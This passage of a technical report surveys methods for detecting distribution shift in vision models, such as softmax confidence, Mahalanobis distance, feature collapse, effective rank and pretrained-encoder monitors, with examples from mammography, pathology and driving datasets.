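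The experiment tests the orthogonal blind spot imperfectly. Anthony and Kamnitsas computed the Mahalanobis distance from an early layer because earlier work had found that artefacts such as rulers are easiest to detect there. Some of the advantage may therefore come from information that later layers discarded before it reached the head. Anthony and Kamnitsas report that the weakness at detecting errors appeared whichever layer they used.

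In a further test, each monitor could reject predictions by the VGG16, using a threshold set on held-out ordinary images. Rejection by maximum softmax probability (MSP) made the remaining predictions more accurate but barely reduced the proportion of images with artefacts. Among the artefact images it accepted, a larger share of answers were right only because of the artefact. An AUROC for detecting errors counts those answers as correct, but they could be wrong at a hospital where rulers appear next to different kinds of lesion.

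Filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed more of the artefact images, but the remaining predictions could be less accurate than before. Applying both monitors in turn left predictions that were more accurate and less affected by artefacts, but it rejected more images.

### Unseen kinds of a known class

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) studies a shift in which each image looks normal. A model learns a broad class such as "dog" from some breeds and then receives images of other breeds. The label "dog" is still correct, so the shift adds no new class. In this report's terms it is a covariate shift, although the the content of the images changes instead of their style.

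Their largest dataset, ImageNet-25, has 25 broad classes. The training images cover 383 subtypes of these classes, and the test images cover another 3,872. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are smaller, with two seen and two unseen subtypes per class. The fourth dataset uses photographs from iNaturalist, with 25 biological orders as the classes and species as the subtypes. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 that the team trained from scratch on the broad labels. The last two columns give AUROCs for separating unseen subtypes from seen ones.

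| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Mean confidence, seen → unseen | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 0.56 | 0.47 |

On ImageNet-25, accuracy fell by 30.3 percentage points, but average confidence fell by only 11.2. Su and colleagues call this silent overconfidence, and they found it in all five network designs they tested, including a transformer. A monitor that tracks average confidence over many images might well raise an alarm at a fall of that size. But anyone who used the confidence to estimate accuracy would expect about 82%, when the actual accuracy is 61%.

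Confidence was also less useful for judging single images. On the three datasets other than iNaturalist, the AUROC for separating wrong from right answers was 0.15 to 0.18 lower on unseen subtypes than on seen ones. An MSP threshold that flags 5% of images of seen subtypes flagged 12% to 16% of images of unseen subtypes.

Su and colleagues then checked whether confidence would fall as much if something else caused the same loss of accuracy. They corrupted images of the seen subtypes in 15 ways, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. For each type of corruption, they estimated how much confidence falls at the severity that lowers accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes do. Averaged over the four datasets, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points and unseen subtypes by 9.9. Corruption lowered confidence more in all four datasets, though the comparison is weakest for iNaturalist,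 where only three of the 15 corruptions could be matched in this way.

The Mahalanobis distance ranked the unseen subtypes as slightly more normal than the seen ones. According to Su and colleagues, training a network only on the label "dog" does not require it to preserve the differences between breeds, so a new breed gets much the same features as the old ones. The MSP responded somewhat, which suggests that the features changed mainly in directions the head uses. The case for feature distance requires changes mainly in directions the head ignores.

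When the team used a network pretrained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and trained only a new head, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet-25 rose from 0.45 to 0.75. Confidence also fell further, by 14.5 points instead of 11.2, for a similar loss of accuracy. However, the seen subtypes in this dataset are ImageNet classes, so the pretrained network had already learned to tell them apart. General pretraining may not preserve the differences between types of lesion as well for a hospital whose scans are labelled only "benign" or "malignant".

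Temperature scaling helped less on unseen subtypes than its results on seen ones suggested. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence. When Su and colleagues chose the temperature on seen subtypes of ImageNet-25, calibration error fell from 2.5 to 1.4 points on seen subtypes, but only from 21.7 to 17.8 on unseen ones. A temperature fitted to the unseen subtypes would have closed most of the gap, but choosing it requires knowing which images are new.

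More varied training data seems to be a better remedy. Models stayed fairly well calibrated on new subtypes of classes with many subtypes in the training data, such as dogs with 117, but became badly overconfident when a class had few. In a controlled test with the same number of training images per class, increasing the number of seen subtypes from one to four reduced the rise in calibration error from 31 points to 23.

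Bungert and colleagues found a similar but more extreme failure in skin images. They withheld two types of lesion from training, one benign and one malignant, and measured the average error rate on the remaining images as a monitor discards them one at a time, starting with the least confident. With the MSP, this average was 0.5% on familiar lesions, 0.8% on images from new clinics and 49.3% on the withheld types. The best of the nine scores only reduced the last figure to 45.5%. Discarding images at random would give the model's overall error rate, so a value near 50% on a two-class task means the classifier did very badly and its confidence did little to identify the errors.

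### Noise and deliberate attacks

Visible damage lowers confidence more than unseen subtypes do, but often not enough to match the drop in accuracy. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested 14 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Over-confidence, measured as mean confidence minus accuracy, was highest for noise, averaging 0.38. With that gap, a network with a mean confidence of 90% would be right 52% of the time.

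Their study focused on another signal, which compares the network's answers before and after six mild changes to the image, such as a small rotation or a slight blur. It was worse than the MSP at finding errors on clean images, but on noisy images it beat the gap between the two largest logits by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. Blurring worked best, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753. Blur removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise.

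An operator would choose this check only if they knew to expect noise. Over all 19 corruptions, the MSP was slightly better than the new signal, at 0.835 against 0.828. Kalita and Singh also combined the new signal with confidence, but when they fitted the combination on other kinds of corruption, it improved error detection under noise by only 0.002.

An attacker can produce confident errors by changing each pixel slightly in whatever direction makes the network wrong. With changes of at most 2/255 of the pixel range, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an AUROC of 0.37 for separating ordinary images from attacked ones, so it tended to rank the attacked images as more normal. At 8/255, its AUROC was 0.02. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.72 and 0.88 in the same two tests, which is consistent with attacked images spreading more than ordinary ones in feature directions where ordinary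 images vary little. But this attack was not designed to evade a monitor, and Kalita and Singh did not test the Mahalanobis distance against one that was.

### Objects that get no score

The signals described so far are meant for models that give one answer per image. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives every box a label and a confidence score. If it misses a pedestrian, it draws no box, so there is no low score to trigger an alarm.

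Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, studied such misses by changing an object's surroundings while preserving its appearance. They tested five detectors using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked the objects. In one experiment, they selected photographs with a single marked object and replaced the background with another natural scene. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, and the detectors drew 31% to 44% fewer boxes overall. False detections also fell by a third or more, probably in part because the team had chosen new backgrounds that contained no detectable objects.

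They also checked whether the missed objects still had boxes with scores too low to count. For each object, they looked for a predicted box of any confidence that overlapped it sufficiently. In the scenes where the object was least likely to occur, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%. Among objects that had a box both before and after the change, average confidence fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered some of the missed objects, but many had no suitable box.

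A monitor that averages box confidence would have the same problem as that second figure, since it can only include objects the detector still finds. Counting boxes is not a reliable substitute, because a street with fewer pedestrians also produces fewer boxes.

Pasting an object onto a new background can leave traces that affect a detector, but Zlotnikov and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in unaltered photographs. They ranked objects by how often each occurs in the kind of scene shown. In the least typical fifth, detectors missed between 29% and 66% more objects than in the middle fifth, where they did best.

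Monitoring the image as a whole is one way to avoid depending on the boxes. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small extra network to several layers of a detector. During training, the same sequence of blur, noise, compression or other damage is applied to two different photographs. The extra network is trained to give both a similar feature vector, and to give photographs with different damage different vectors. The features therefore describe the quality of an image and depend little on what it shows.

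The average vector of clean training images serves as the reference point. For a new image with vector v, where both v and the reference μ have length 1, the score is

$$S(x) = 1 - v^\top \mu$$

A clean image scores close to zero, and the score is available even if the detector finds nothing. Becker and colleagues set the threshold using clean images, so they need no examples of failure.

The table gives AUROCs for separating clean COCO photographs from corrupted ones. The confidence row uses the best of the confidence scores at the highest severity.

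| Signal | Mildest corruption | Most severe corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the top three boxes | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| kNN | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| GRAM | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Degradation features | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because it trained on damaged images and the standard feature distances did not. The training and test corruptions both included types such as blur, noise and compression, though they were not identical. Real weather was harder to detect. On one set of driving images, the AUROC was 0.69 for heavy snow, 0.77 for dense fog and 0.79 for heavy rain. Adding artificial weather effects to the training raised these to 0.72, 0.82 and 0.87.

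Becker and colleagues describe the score as a warning about the image, because a detector may handle a degraded image well and fail on a clean one. Their monitor can raise an alarm when fog leaves a detector with no boxes to score. It would be poor at catching the misses that Zlotnikov and colleagues found in unaltered photographs, where an object was in an unusual place but the image could be sharp.

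## When feature distance misses the shift too

Feature distance can detect a shift only if the shift changes the network's features. A classifier learns features that separate its labelled classes, and these may not include the information a monitor needs. Li and colleagues trained a small ResNet on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because the network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs. The below-chance results on unseen subtypes in the previous section probably have the same cause.

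### Training on one kind of image

Information about the camera can disappear in the same way. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on mammograms from a single scanner. Every image has that scanner's texture, whatever the diagnosis, so the texture doesn't help predict the label. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) call this loss of information "domain-sensitivity collapse", where a domain is the visual context that all the training images share, such as a sensor or a photographic style.

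They illustrate the mechanism with a simplified linear model in which an image is the sum of a part that depends on its class and a part that does not. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on large weights. A weight on the second part adds to the penalty without helping classification, so the best solution sets it to zero. A new scanner that changes only this part of the image then leaves the features unchanged. In deep networks, data augmentation can have a similar effect. Developers often train on randomly recoloured copies of each image, which teaches the network to ignore colour.

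The same group had earlier made the argument in terms of information. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, split an image into domain features x_d and class features x_y, and assume that the two are independent. They prove that the most compressed representation z that still predicts the label satisfies

$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They describe this loss as inevitable, but it is inevitable only for a network that compresses perfectly, and they accept that real networks may not. The mutual information also refers to the images the network trained on. Even a value of zero would not determine how the network responds to a texture it has never seen.

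To cover partial collapse, they use Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information. A detector that works well shows that the features contain domain information. They also take poor detection as a sign that little of this information is left, but this is less convincing because a detector may fail to use information that is there.

### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions the features really use. The calculation starts from the covariance matrix of all the training vectors, ignoring class. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along its principal directions. Dividing each by their sum gives its share of the total variance, q_i, and

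$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is 10 when ten directions share the variance equally and 1 when a single direction has all of it. Variances of 4, 2 and 2 in three directions give an effective rank of 2.83.

In a fully collapsed network, every feature vector lies on its class mean. The means of C classes span at most C − 1 directions, so the effective rank cannot exceed C − 1. It reaches that value if the classes are equally common and equally spaced. The ratio of effective rank to the number of classes is then slightly below 1, even if the network computes 2,048 features.

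Yang and colleagues measured this ratio for a ResNet-50 on eight single-domain datasets. For each dataset, they trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on about two-thirds of the classes and kept the rest for testing. The table also gives the share of total variance that lies within classes. The last column gives the share of ordinary images that a Mahalanobis monitor flags when its threshold catches 95% of images from unrelated collections, such as house numbers, textures and chest X-rays. The paper calls this false-alarm rate FPR@95, treating OOD images as the positives.

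| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Rank ÷ classes | Variance within classes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (tissue slides) | 6 | 5.2 | 0.86 | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| Fashion (product images) | 7 | 6.2 | 0.88 | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Food (photographs) | 67 | 65.3 | 0.97 | 2.0% | 52.2% |
| Tissue (kidney microscopy) | 5 | 5.3 | 1.06 | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Yoga (photographs) | 4 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 65.1% | 30.2% |
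| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 7 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Garbage (photographs) | 6 | 79.0 | 13.2 | 77.2% | 14.5% |
| Rock (photographs) | 5 | 307.9 | 61.6 | 89.5% | 46.5% |

Six of the eight datasets have a ratio between 0.86 and 1.15, which is strong evidence that the features concentrate in about as many directions as there are classes. The ranks of Colon and Fashion are within 0.2 of C − 1. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher ranks of Garbage and Rock to the variety of images within each class, which the network cannot discard without losing information it needs to classify images.

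The last column fits the theory less well. If collapse were the main reason feature distance fails, Rock should be among the easiest datasets to monitor, but its false-alarm rate is higher than that of five of the six collapsed datasets. However, Rock has only 1,245 training images for 2,048 features, too few to estimate the covariance well. Food, Rock and Yoga also consist of ordinary photographs, as do several of the unrelated collections, so OOD images may be harder to tell from familiar ones for these datasets than for tissue slides. A low effective rank shows that the features have collapsed, but it doesn't predict how well the Mahalanobis distance will work on a given dataset.

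### The distance theorem and the small directions

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a collapse can separate the scores of ID and OOD images. They divide each feature vector into a part inside the class subspace, the few directions with most of the variance, and a part outside it. Suppose that the outside part has an average squared length of at most τ² for both kinds of image, and that inside the subspace the two kinds differ by at most ε. For the kNN distance S, the theorem states

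$$W_1(S_{\text{ID}}, S_{\text{OOD}}) \le L_k \, \varepsilon + 4 L_k \, \tau^2$$

where L_k is at most 1. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which the scores of one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. In words, if unfamiliar images look ordinary inside the class subspace and neither group extends far outside it, their distances to the training data must be similar.

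The second term should be proportional to τ, because the score is an unsquared distance and the factor of 4τ² in the proof comes from a bound on squared distances. The corrected bound is weaker for small τ. Both versions limit only the absolute gap between in-distribution and OOD scores, but detection depends on the gap relative to the spread of the scores. If in-distribution images scored between 0.010 and 0.011 and OOD images between 0.012 and 0.013, W₁ would be 0.002 but the AUROC would be 1.

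Their measurements suggest that such small differences exist. In 38 of the 40 train-test splits, including 28 of the 30 from the six collapsed datasets, OOD images had on average more energy (a longer feature component) outside the class subspace than ID images did. So the network had shrunk the domain information without erasing it. The Mahalanobis distance is good at detecting this kind of difference.

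Yang and colleagues argue that the Mahalanobis distance fails anyway, because of regularization. Developers often add a constant λ to every variance to keep the covariance matrix invertible. The part of the vector outside the class subspace then contributes at most

$$\frac{\lVert P_\perp (h - \mu) \rVert^2}{\lambda}$$

to the squared distance, where P_⊥ keeps only that part of the deviation from the class mean μ. If the numerator is small compared with λ, the monitor can hardly respond to it.

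In the two-feature network from the section on feature distance, the regularization λ can determine whether the monitor detects the shift. The overall variances are 5 and 0.04, which give an effective rank of only 1.05. The Mahalanobis distance still detects the shifted vector (2, 1), because its squared distance of 25 is far above the threshold of about 6. Adding λ = 1 to the within-class variances reduces the squared distance to 1²/1.04 = 0.96. A new threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images would be about 2, so the monitor would accept the same vector.

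The results for the different scores fit this explanation better than they fit a complete loss of information. Averaged over the eight datasets, the false-alarm rate for unrelated images was 22% for the Mahalanobis distance, 35% for kNN and 50% for the MSP. kNN does not rescale the small directions, and the MSP depends on a head that gives them little weight. For the withheld classes, which share the sensor or style of the training images, the Mahalanobis distance was only slightly better than the MSP, with a rate of 68% compared with 71%.

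Other studies disagree about whether tightly clustered classes harm OOD detection. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with more tightly clustered classes were better at detecting new kinds of object (correlation 0.77). They used the energy score, and their training images came from many visual settings. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found the opposite with a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. Adding a training penalty that pulls feature vectors towards their class means lowered the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.948 to 0.937. This is weak evidence because the drop is small and Ray trained part of the detector on house numbers, one of the three kinds of OOD image in the test.

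The two results are compatible if tight classes help detect images that fall between classes but make it harder to detect changes unrelated to class. A new scanner is more likely to cause a change unrelated to class.

### A distance that weights the wrong directions

Even if the features contain the difference, the distance may give it too little weight. Li and colleagues tried to separate the two problems using four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two transformers. For each OOD collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to tell ID from OOD feature vectors using examples of both, and tested it on new images. A real monitor doesn't have examples of both. The oracle still made errors on the harder collections, and Li and colleagues call this remaining error, one minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible. When they compared 12 networks, the largest, pretrained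 on images from the internet, still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

"Irreducible" is too strong for what a linear classifier can show. Suppose a single feature lies between −1 and 1 for ordinary images, and near −3 or 3 equally often for OOD images. Any linear score ranks half of the OOD images above the ordinary ones and half below, so its AUROC is 0.5, but the squared distance from zero separates them perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance is also quadratic in the features, so a linear oracle doesn't set an upper limit on its performance. The likelihood ratio between the two feature distributions sets the limit for a given set of features. A linear classifier can match it in special cases, such as two Gaussians with the same covariance. Earlier layers may also contain information that the final features lack.

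A good oracle score proves that the information is present, which makes the second part of the experiment more convincing. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the ID and OOD features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across the networks, and closed nearly all of the gap to the linear oracle for the transformers. For them, two quite different methods with access to OOD images therefore reached about the same accuracy. This gives some support to the idea of a limit, although a nonlinear classifier would be a better test.

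The components that helped detect one OOD collection didn't necessarily help with others. For a small transformer, the top 32 components chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that collection but made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs considerably worse. Similarly, an operator who tunes a monitor on last year's change of scanner could make it less sensitive to a fault in the next scanner. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using ID data alone, but on ImageNet-OOD they gave the transformers little or no improvement over the plain Mahalanobis distance.

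A fixed rule, such as always using the low-variance directions, wouldn't solve this. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the detector's errors using only the K directions with the highest or lowest variance on ImageNet. Some networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k got its best result mainly from the low-variance end. Large average differences between ID and OOD images didn't guarantee good detection, since scores also vary among ordinary images.

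*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) proposes a way to correct weights distorted by unusual training images. The method adjusts the covariance for each incoming image, but only outside the principal directions of the training features. This may repair a badly estimated covariance, but choosing which directions to adjust still requires an assumption about where OOD images differ.

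### Harmless variation that looks far away

A monitor that weights small directions heavily will also react to small, harmless changes. Suppose a software update on the mammography machine slightly alters the texture of its images without affecting the diagnosis. In the two-feature network, the update adds 0.4 to h₂, which the classifier head ignores, so the logits and the model's answers stay the same.

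The standard deviation of h₂ is 0.2, so the update moves every image by two standard deviations. With Gaussian features and the threshold of about 6, the share of images flagged rises from 5% to about 42%. Across 9,266 cases, the number in the London deployment, that means about 3,850 alarms instead of 460, although no predictions change. If a radiologist has to review every alarm, this is a lot of extra work. Raising the threshold reduces that work but makes the monitor less sensitive to a scanner that removes evidence of a tumour and changes the texture by a similar amount.

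The length of the feature vector can also cause false alarms. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that feature lengths vary strongly within and between classes, in ways that do not match the fitted Gaussians. In the two-feature network, the vector (5, 0) points in the same direction as the class mean (2, 0), and the head assigns it an even higher probability of belonging to that class. Its squared distance is 9, so the monitor flags it. Dividing by length would prevent this false alarm, but would also hide any shift that mainly changes the length.

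Developers try to make classifiers insensitive to harmless variation, and Li and colleagues point out that this conflicts with using the same classifier to detect shift. For mild covariate shifts, such as images from a different hospital, they argue that an operator may prefer a model that handles the images well to one that flags them. A network that learns to ignore the texture a scanner gives its images may generalise better to new scanners, but its features will contain less evidence that the scanner has changed.

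### Checks before deployment

Several checks can reveal these problems without labels for the deployment images. Effective rank and the share of variance within classes need only the training features and training labels. If the rank is close to the number of classes and almost no variance lies within them, the features may contain little information about anything except class. The two measures can disagree, so both are worth computing. Yoga has a ratio of 1.13, which suggests collapse, but 65% of its variance lies within classes.

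Published values of effective rank aren't always comparable, because definitions differ. Janiak and colleagues divide the total variance by the largest eigenvalue, which gives 2 for variances of 4, 2 and 2 instead of 2.83. They also propose a measure that predicts Mahalanobis performance from ID data alone. It multiplies the number of directions in which the features vary locally by the rate at which within-class variance falls from one principal direction to the next. Lower values were associated with better detection across the networks they tested, so the measure could help an operator choose between candidate networks. However, all those networks used ImageNet as ID data, and the study doesn't set a safe value for a hospital.

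When they used the measure to choose how strongly to normalize each network's feature lengths, the average FPR@95 was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for Mahalanobis++ and 37.2% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. Measurements of in-distribution data can therefore improve a detector slightly, but they can't show which shifts it will miss.

A more direct check is to run the monitor on images known to be foreign. A hospital could use scans from another manufacturer's machines, scans of another body part, and copies of ordinary scans with simulated faults. The operator needs to know where these images came from, but doesn't need diagnoses for them. If the Mahalanobis distance doesn't flag them, the operator can train a linear classifier to separate their feature vectors from ordinary ones and test it on held-out images. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain the difference, and a smaller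 λ or a different choice of directions may help. If it fails, the information may be missing from that layer, and the operator can try an earlier layer or a separate encoder.

The foreign images should include difficult cases. Missing photographs of house numbers is a serious problem, but a monitor may still miss a new scanner even if it catches them. In Yang and colleagues' tests, monitors did much worse on withheld classes than on unrelated images. The hospital should also include harmless changes, such as scans taken before and after a routine software update, and count the alarms they cause.

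## Using a separate pretrained encoder as the monitor

If the task model's features do not capture the difference between old and new images, the operator can leave that model unchanged and also run each image through a separate pretrained encoder with fixed weights. The monitor then compares the resulting feature vector with the encoder's vectors for the task model's training images, using any density or distance score.

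The encoder may retain information that the task model has discarded, such as the texture that a hospital's only scanner gives its images. A general-purpose encoder is trained on many kinds of image, which differ in texture, colour and style as well as content, and it is not trained to reduce a mammogram to a diagnosis.

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues show that training on one task removes this advantage. They used DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on a large unlabelled image collection. When they kept its weights fixed, a Mahalanobis monitor that caught 95% of images from unrelated collections also flagged 1.09% of ordinary images. After they fine-tuned the encoder to classify the images in each single-domain dataset, the false-alarm rate was 22.3%.

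A separate encoder also suits a hospital that has bought a closed commercial product and cannot access its features or logits. However, the monitor's score does not depend on how the task model handles an image, so a foggy photograph would get the same score whether the task model works well in fog or fails completely.

The main drawback is that a second network must run on every image. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, measured encoder speeds on an NVIDIA A40 graphics card with images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. The fastest encoder processed 64 images per second, and the slowest, which was also the best detector in most tests, processed 16. At that speed, a car whose camera records 30 frames per second could check only about every second frame. For a hospital, a fraction of a second per mammogram hardly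 matters. If the task model already uses a fixed encoder, the monitor can reuse its features and only has to compute the score. The diffusion-based score from Barkley and colleagues took 5.4 milliseconds for a vector of 2,560 numbers.

### Street scenes

Keser and colleagues compared four encoder families, using only the image encoder from each. CLIP was trained on 400 million images paired with text, and DINO was trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. DINOv2 is DINO's successor, and Grounding DINO is an object detector that also accepts text descriptions.

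Keser and colleagues fitted five kinds of model to the feature vectors of Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. Two use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors regardless of their lengths. One of these averages the similarity to every training vector, and the other measures the similarity to the mean vector. The researchers consider the averaging method too slow for real-time use, but it needs only one dot product if the monitor stores the average of the length-normalized training vectors. The other three models are a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data, a Gaussian mixture and a normalizing flow.

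The table shows FPR@95, the share of shifted images that the monitor accepts, for the normalizing flow with one of the two best versions of each encoder. For the real weather conditions, the reference images are clear-weather scenes from ACDC, another driving dataset.

| Shift | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects on the road | 37% | 59% | 46% | 16% |
| Synthetic objects | 43% | 65% | 69% | 2% |
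| Light synthetic fog | 67% | 52% | 83% | 36% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 21% | 9% | 54% | 0% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 47% | 33% | 80% | 5% |
| Synthetic rain | 4% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Real fog | 4% | 35% | 46% | 8% |
| Real night | 23% | 27% | 31% | 2% |
| Real rain | 22% | 58% | 58% | 35% |
| Real snow | 3% | 34% | 28% | 4% |

Grounding DINO did best in most rows, but CLIP was better on real rain. The synthetic rain includes drops on the lens, while the real photographs mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. A monitor that detects synthetic rain perfectly can still miss a third of the real rain photographs. DINOv2 did worst in most of the weather and lighting tests, even though its training data included Cityscapes and ACDC. General-purpose encoders may also learn to ignore changes in lighting and weather, so monitors that use them can miss those changes.

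Grounding DINO's results depended heavily on the density model. On synthetic objects, its FPR@95 was 83% with average similarity, 58% with the Gaussian mixture and 2% with the flow. The 2% may overstate how well the flow recognises foreign objects, because an image generator inserted the objects into Cityscapes photographs and the flow may be responding partly to traces the generator left. On real objects, the flow's FPR@95 was 16%.

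Two further collections, one of Indian street scenes and one of photographs of unusual road obstacles, combined new objects with a new setting. With most encoders, the monitor accepted almost none of these images. These tests are easier because the monitor can reject an image for its setting without detecting any new object.

The team also ran seven standard detectors on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel. Across four of the shifts, energy, entropy and the maximum logit had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.70, and kNN had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.68. Grounding DINO with the flow scored at least 0.95 on all four. GradNorm, which measures how strongly an image would change the network's weights, came close on weather, with 0.98 for dense fog and 0.99 for rain, but scored only 0.45 on synthetic objects.

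This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a separate encoder, because most of the standard detectors were designed for networks that give one label per image, and the team did not fit a flow or a Mahalanobis distance to the segmentation network's own features. A fairer test kept the flow and changed only how the encoder was trained. More varied pretraining helped with new objects. The monitor wrongly accepted 44% of the images with real objects when it used a Swin-B transformer trained on ImageNet labels, compared with 16% when it used Grounding DINO's Swin-B. But more varied pretraining didn't always help with weather. With a ResNet-50, the monitor wrongly accepted 25% of the dense fog images after ImageNet training and 53% after CLIP's.

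Keser and colleagues then checked whether the flagged images were also the ones the task model got wrong. They applied three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes to the Indian scenes and ranked the scenes by density. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, averaged over classes. A network with a ResNet-50 scored 43.6% on all the scenes, 46.9% on the half with the highest density and 49.4% on the top quarter. The other two networks scored 4 to 5 points higher on the top quarter than on all the scenes.

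The density therefore contains some information about errors, but an improvement of 4 to 6 points is small for discarding three-quarters of the images. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, the same monitor rejected almost every Indian scene. Its ranking of those scenes was modestly useful, but using it as an alarm would have stopped the system altogether. The study didn't compare this ranking with one based on the segmentation network's own confidence, which would have taken less computation.

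### Larger encoders

Barkley and colleagues tested whether detection improves as encoders get larger. They used 59 combinations of encoder and task, 51 with images and eight with text, and did not fine-tune the encoders. They compared two detectors, the Mahalanobis distance to a single pooled Gaussian, which needs no class labels, and their diffusion-based typicality score.

The table gives AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance with three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

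| ID and OOD images | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 and SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 and NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |

The improvement is large on the first three rows, which are the near-OOD cases that are difficult for most detectors. The team had reduced all CIFAR and SVHN images to the same resolution before enlarging them for the encoder, so a difference in sharpness between datasets can't explain those results. Larger encoders were slightly worse at detecting the SVHN house numbers, though all three still separated them almost perfectly.

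On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the average gap between the detectors narrowed from 0.093 with the small encoder to 0.005 with the large one. Barkley and colleagues conclude that feature quality matters more than detector complexity. However, their evidence covers only two detectors, and the Grounding DINO results show that the choice of detector can still be decisive with another encoder.

Their image tests also involve different objects or different collections, and none isolates a change of camera or weather. In the driving study, using a larger encoder didn't help much with fog. The smallest and largest of four DINOv2 encoders both accepted 83% of the lightly fogged images when paired with the flow. A larger encoder doesn't guarantee good detection of new objects either, since the plain Mahalanobis distance did very badly on Fi-ImageNet-1k with DINOv3-7B, which is much larger than any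 encoder in the table.

### Pathology slides

General-purpose encoders learn mostly from photographs, so medical images are a harder test. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two pathology encoders trained on tissue images paired with text. TITAN computes a vector of 768 numbers for a whole slide, and CONCH computes one of 512 numbers for each small patch of the slide.

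The ZIO monitor represents each known diagnosis by the average of two vectors, one computed from its name and the other from a single example slide. It scores a new slide by the slide's highest cosine similarity to any of these averages. ZIO therefore needs no training, but it does need the name of each diagnosis and one labelled slide per diagnosis.

In the main test, the known diagnoses were the two most common types of non-small-cell lung cancer. With TITAN, ZIO had an FPR@95 of 5% for brain tumours, 19% for pancreatic cancer, 25% for breast cancer and 38% for uterine cancer. All these slides came from the same consortium as the lung slides, which makes it less likely that ZIO was detecting differences between laboratories. Kahya and colleagues had classed uterine cancer as far-OOD and pancreatic cancer as near-OOD, but the uterine slides were harder to detect. An operator therefore can't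 assume that the cases a pathologist finds difficult will also be the hardest to detect with an encoder.

Slides with a different kind of stain were easy to detect, with an AUROC above 0.999. Relying on text could fail when the roles were reversed and the differently stained slides were the familiar ones. On a large set of brain slides, the vectors computed from names alone had an AUROC of 0.15, far worse than guessing, while a single example slide was enough to reach 0.9997.

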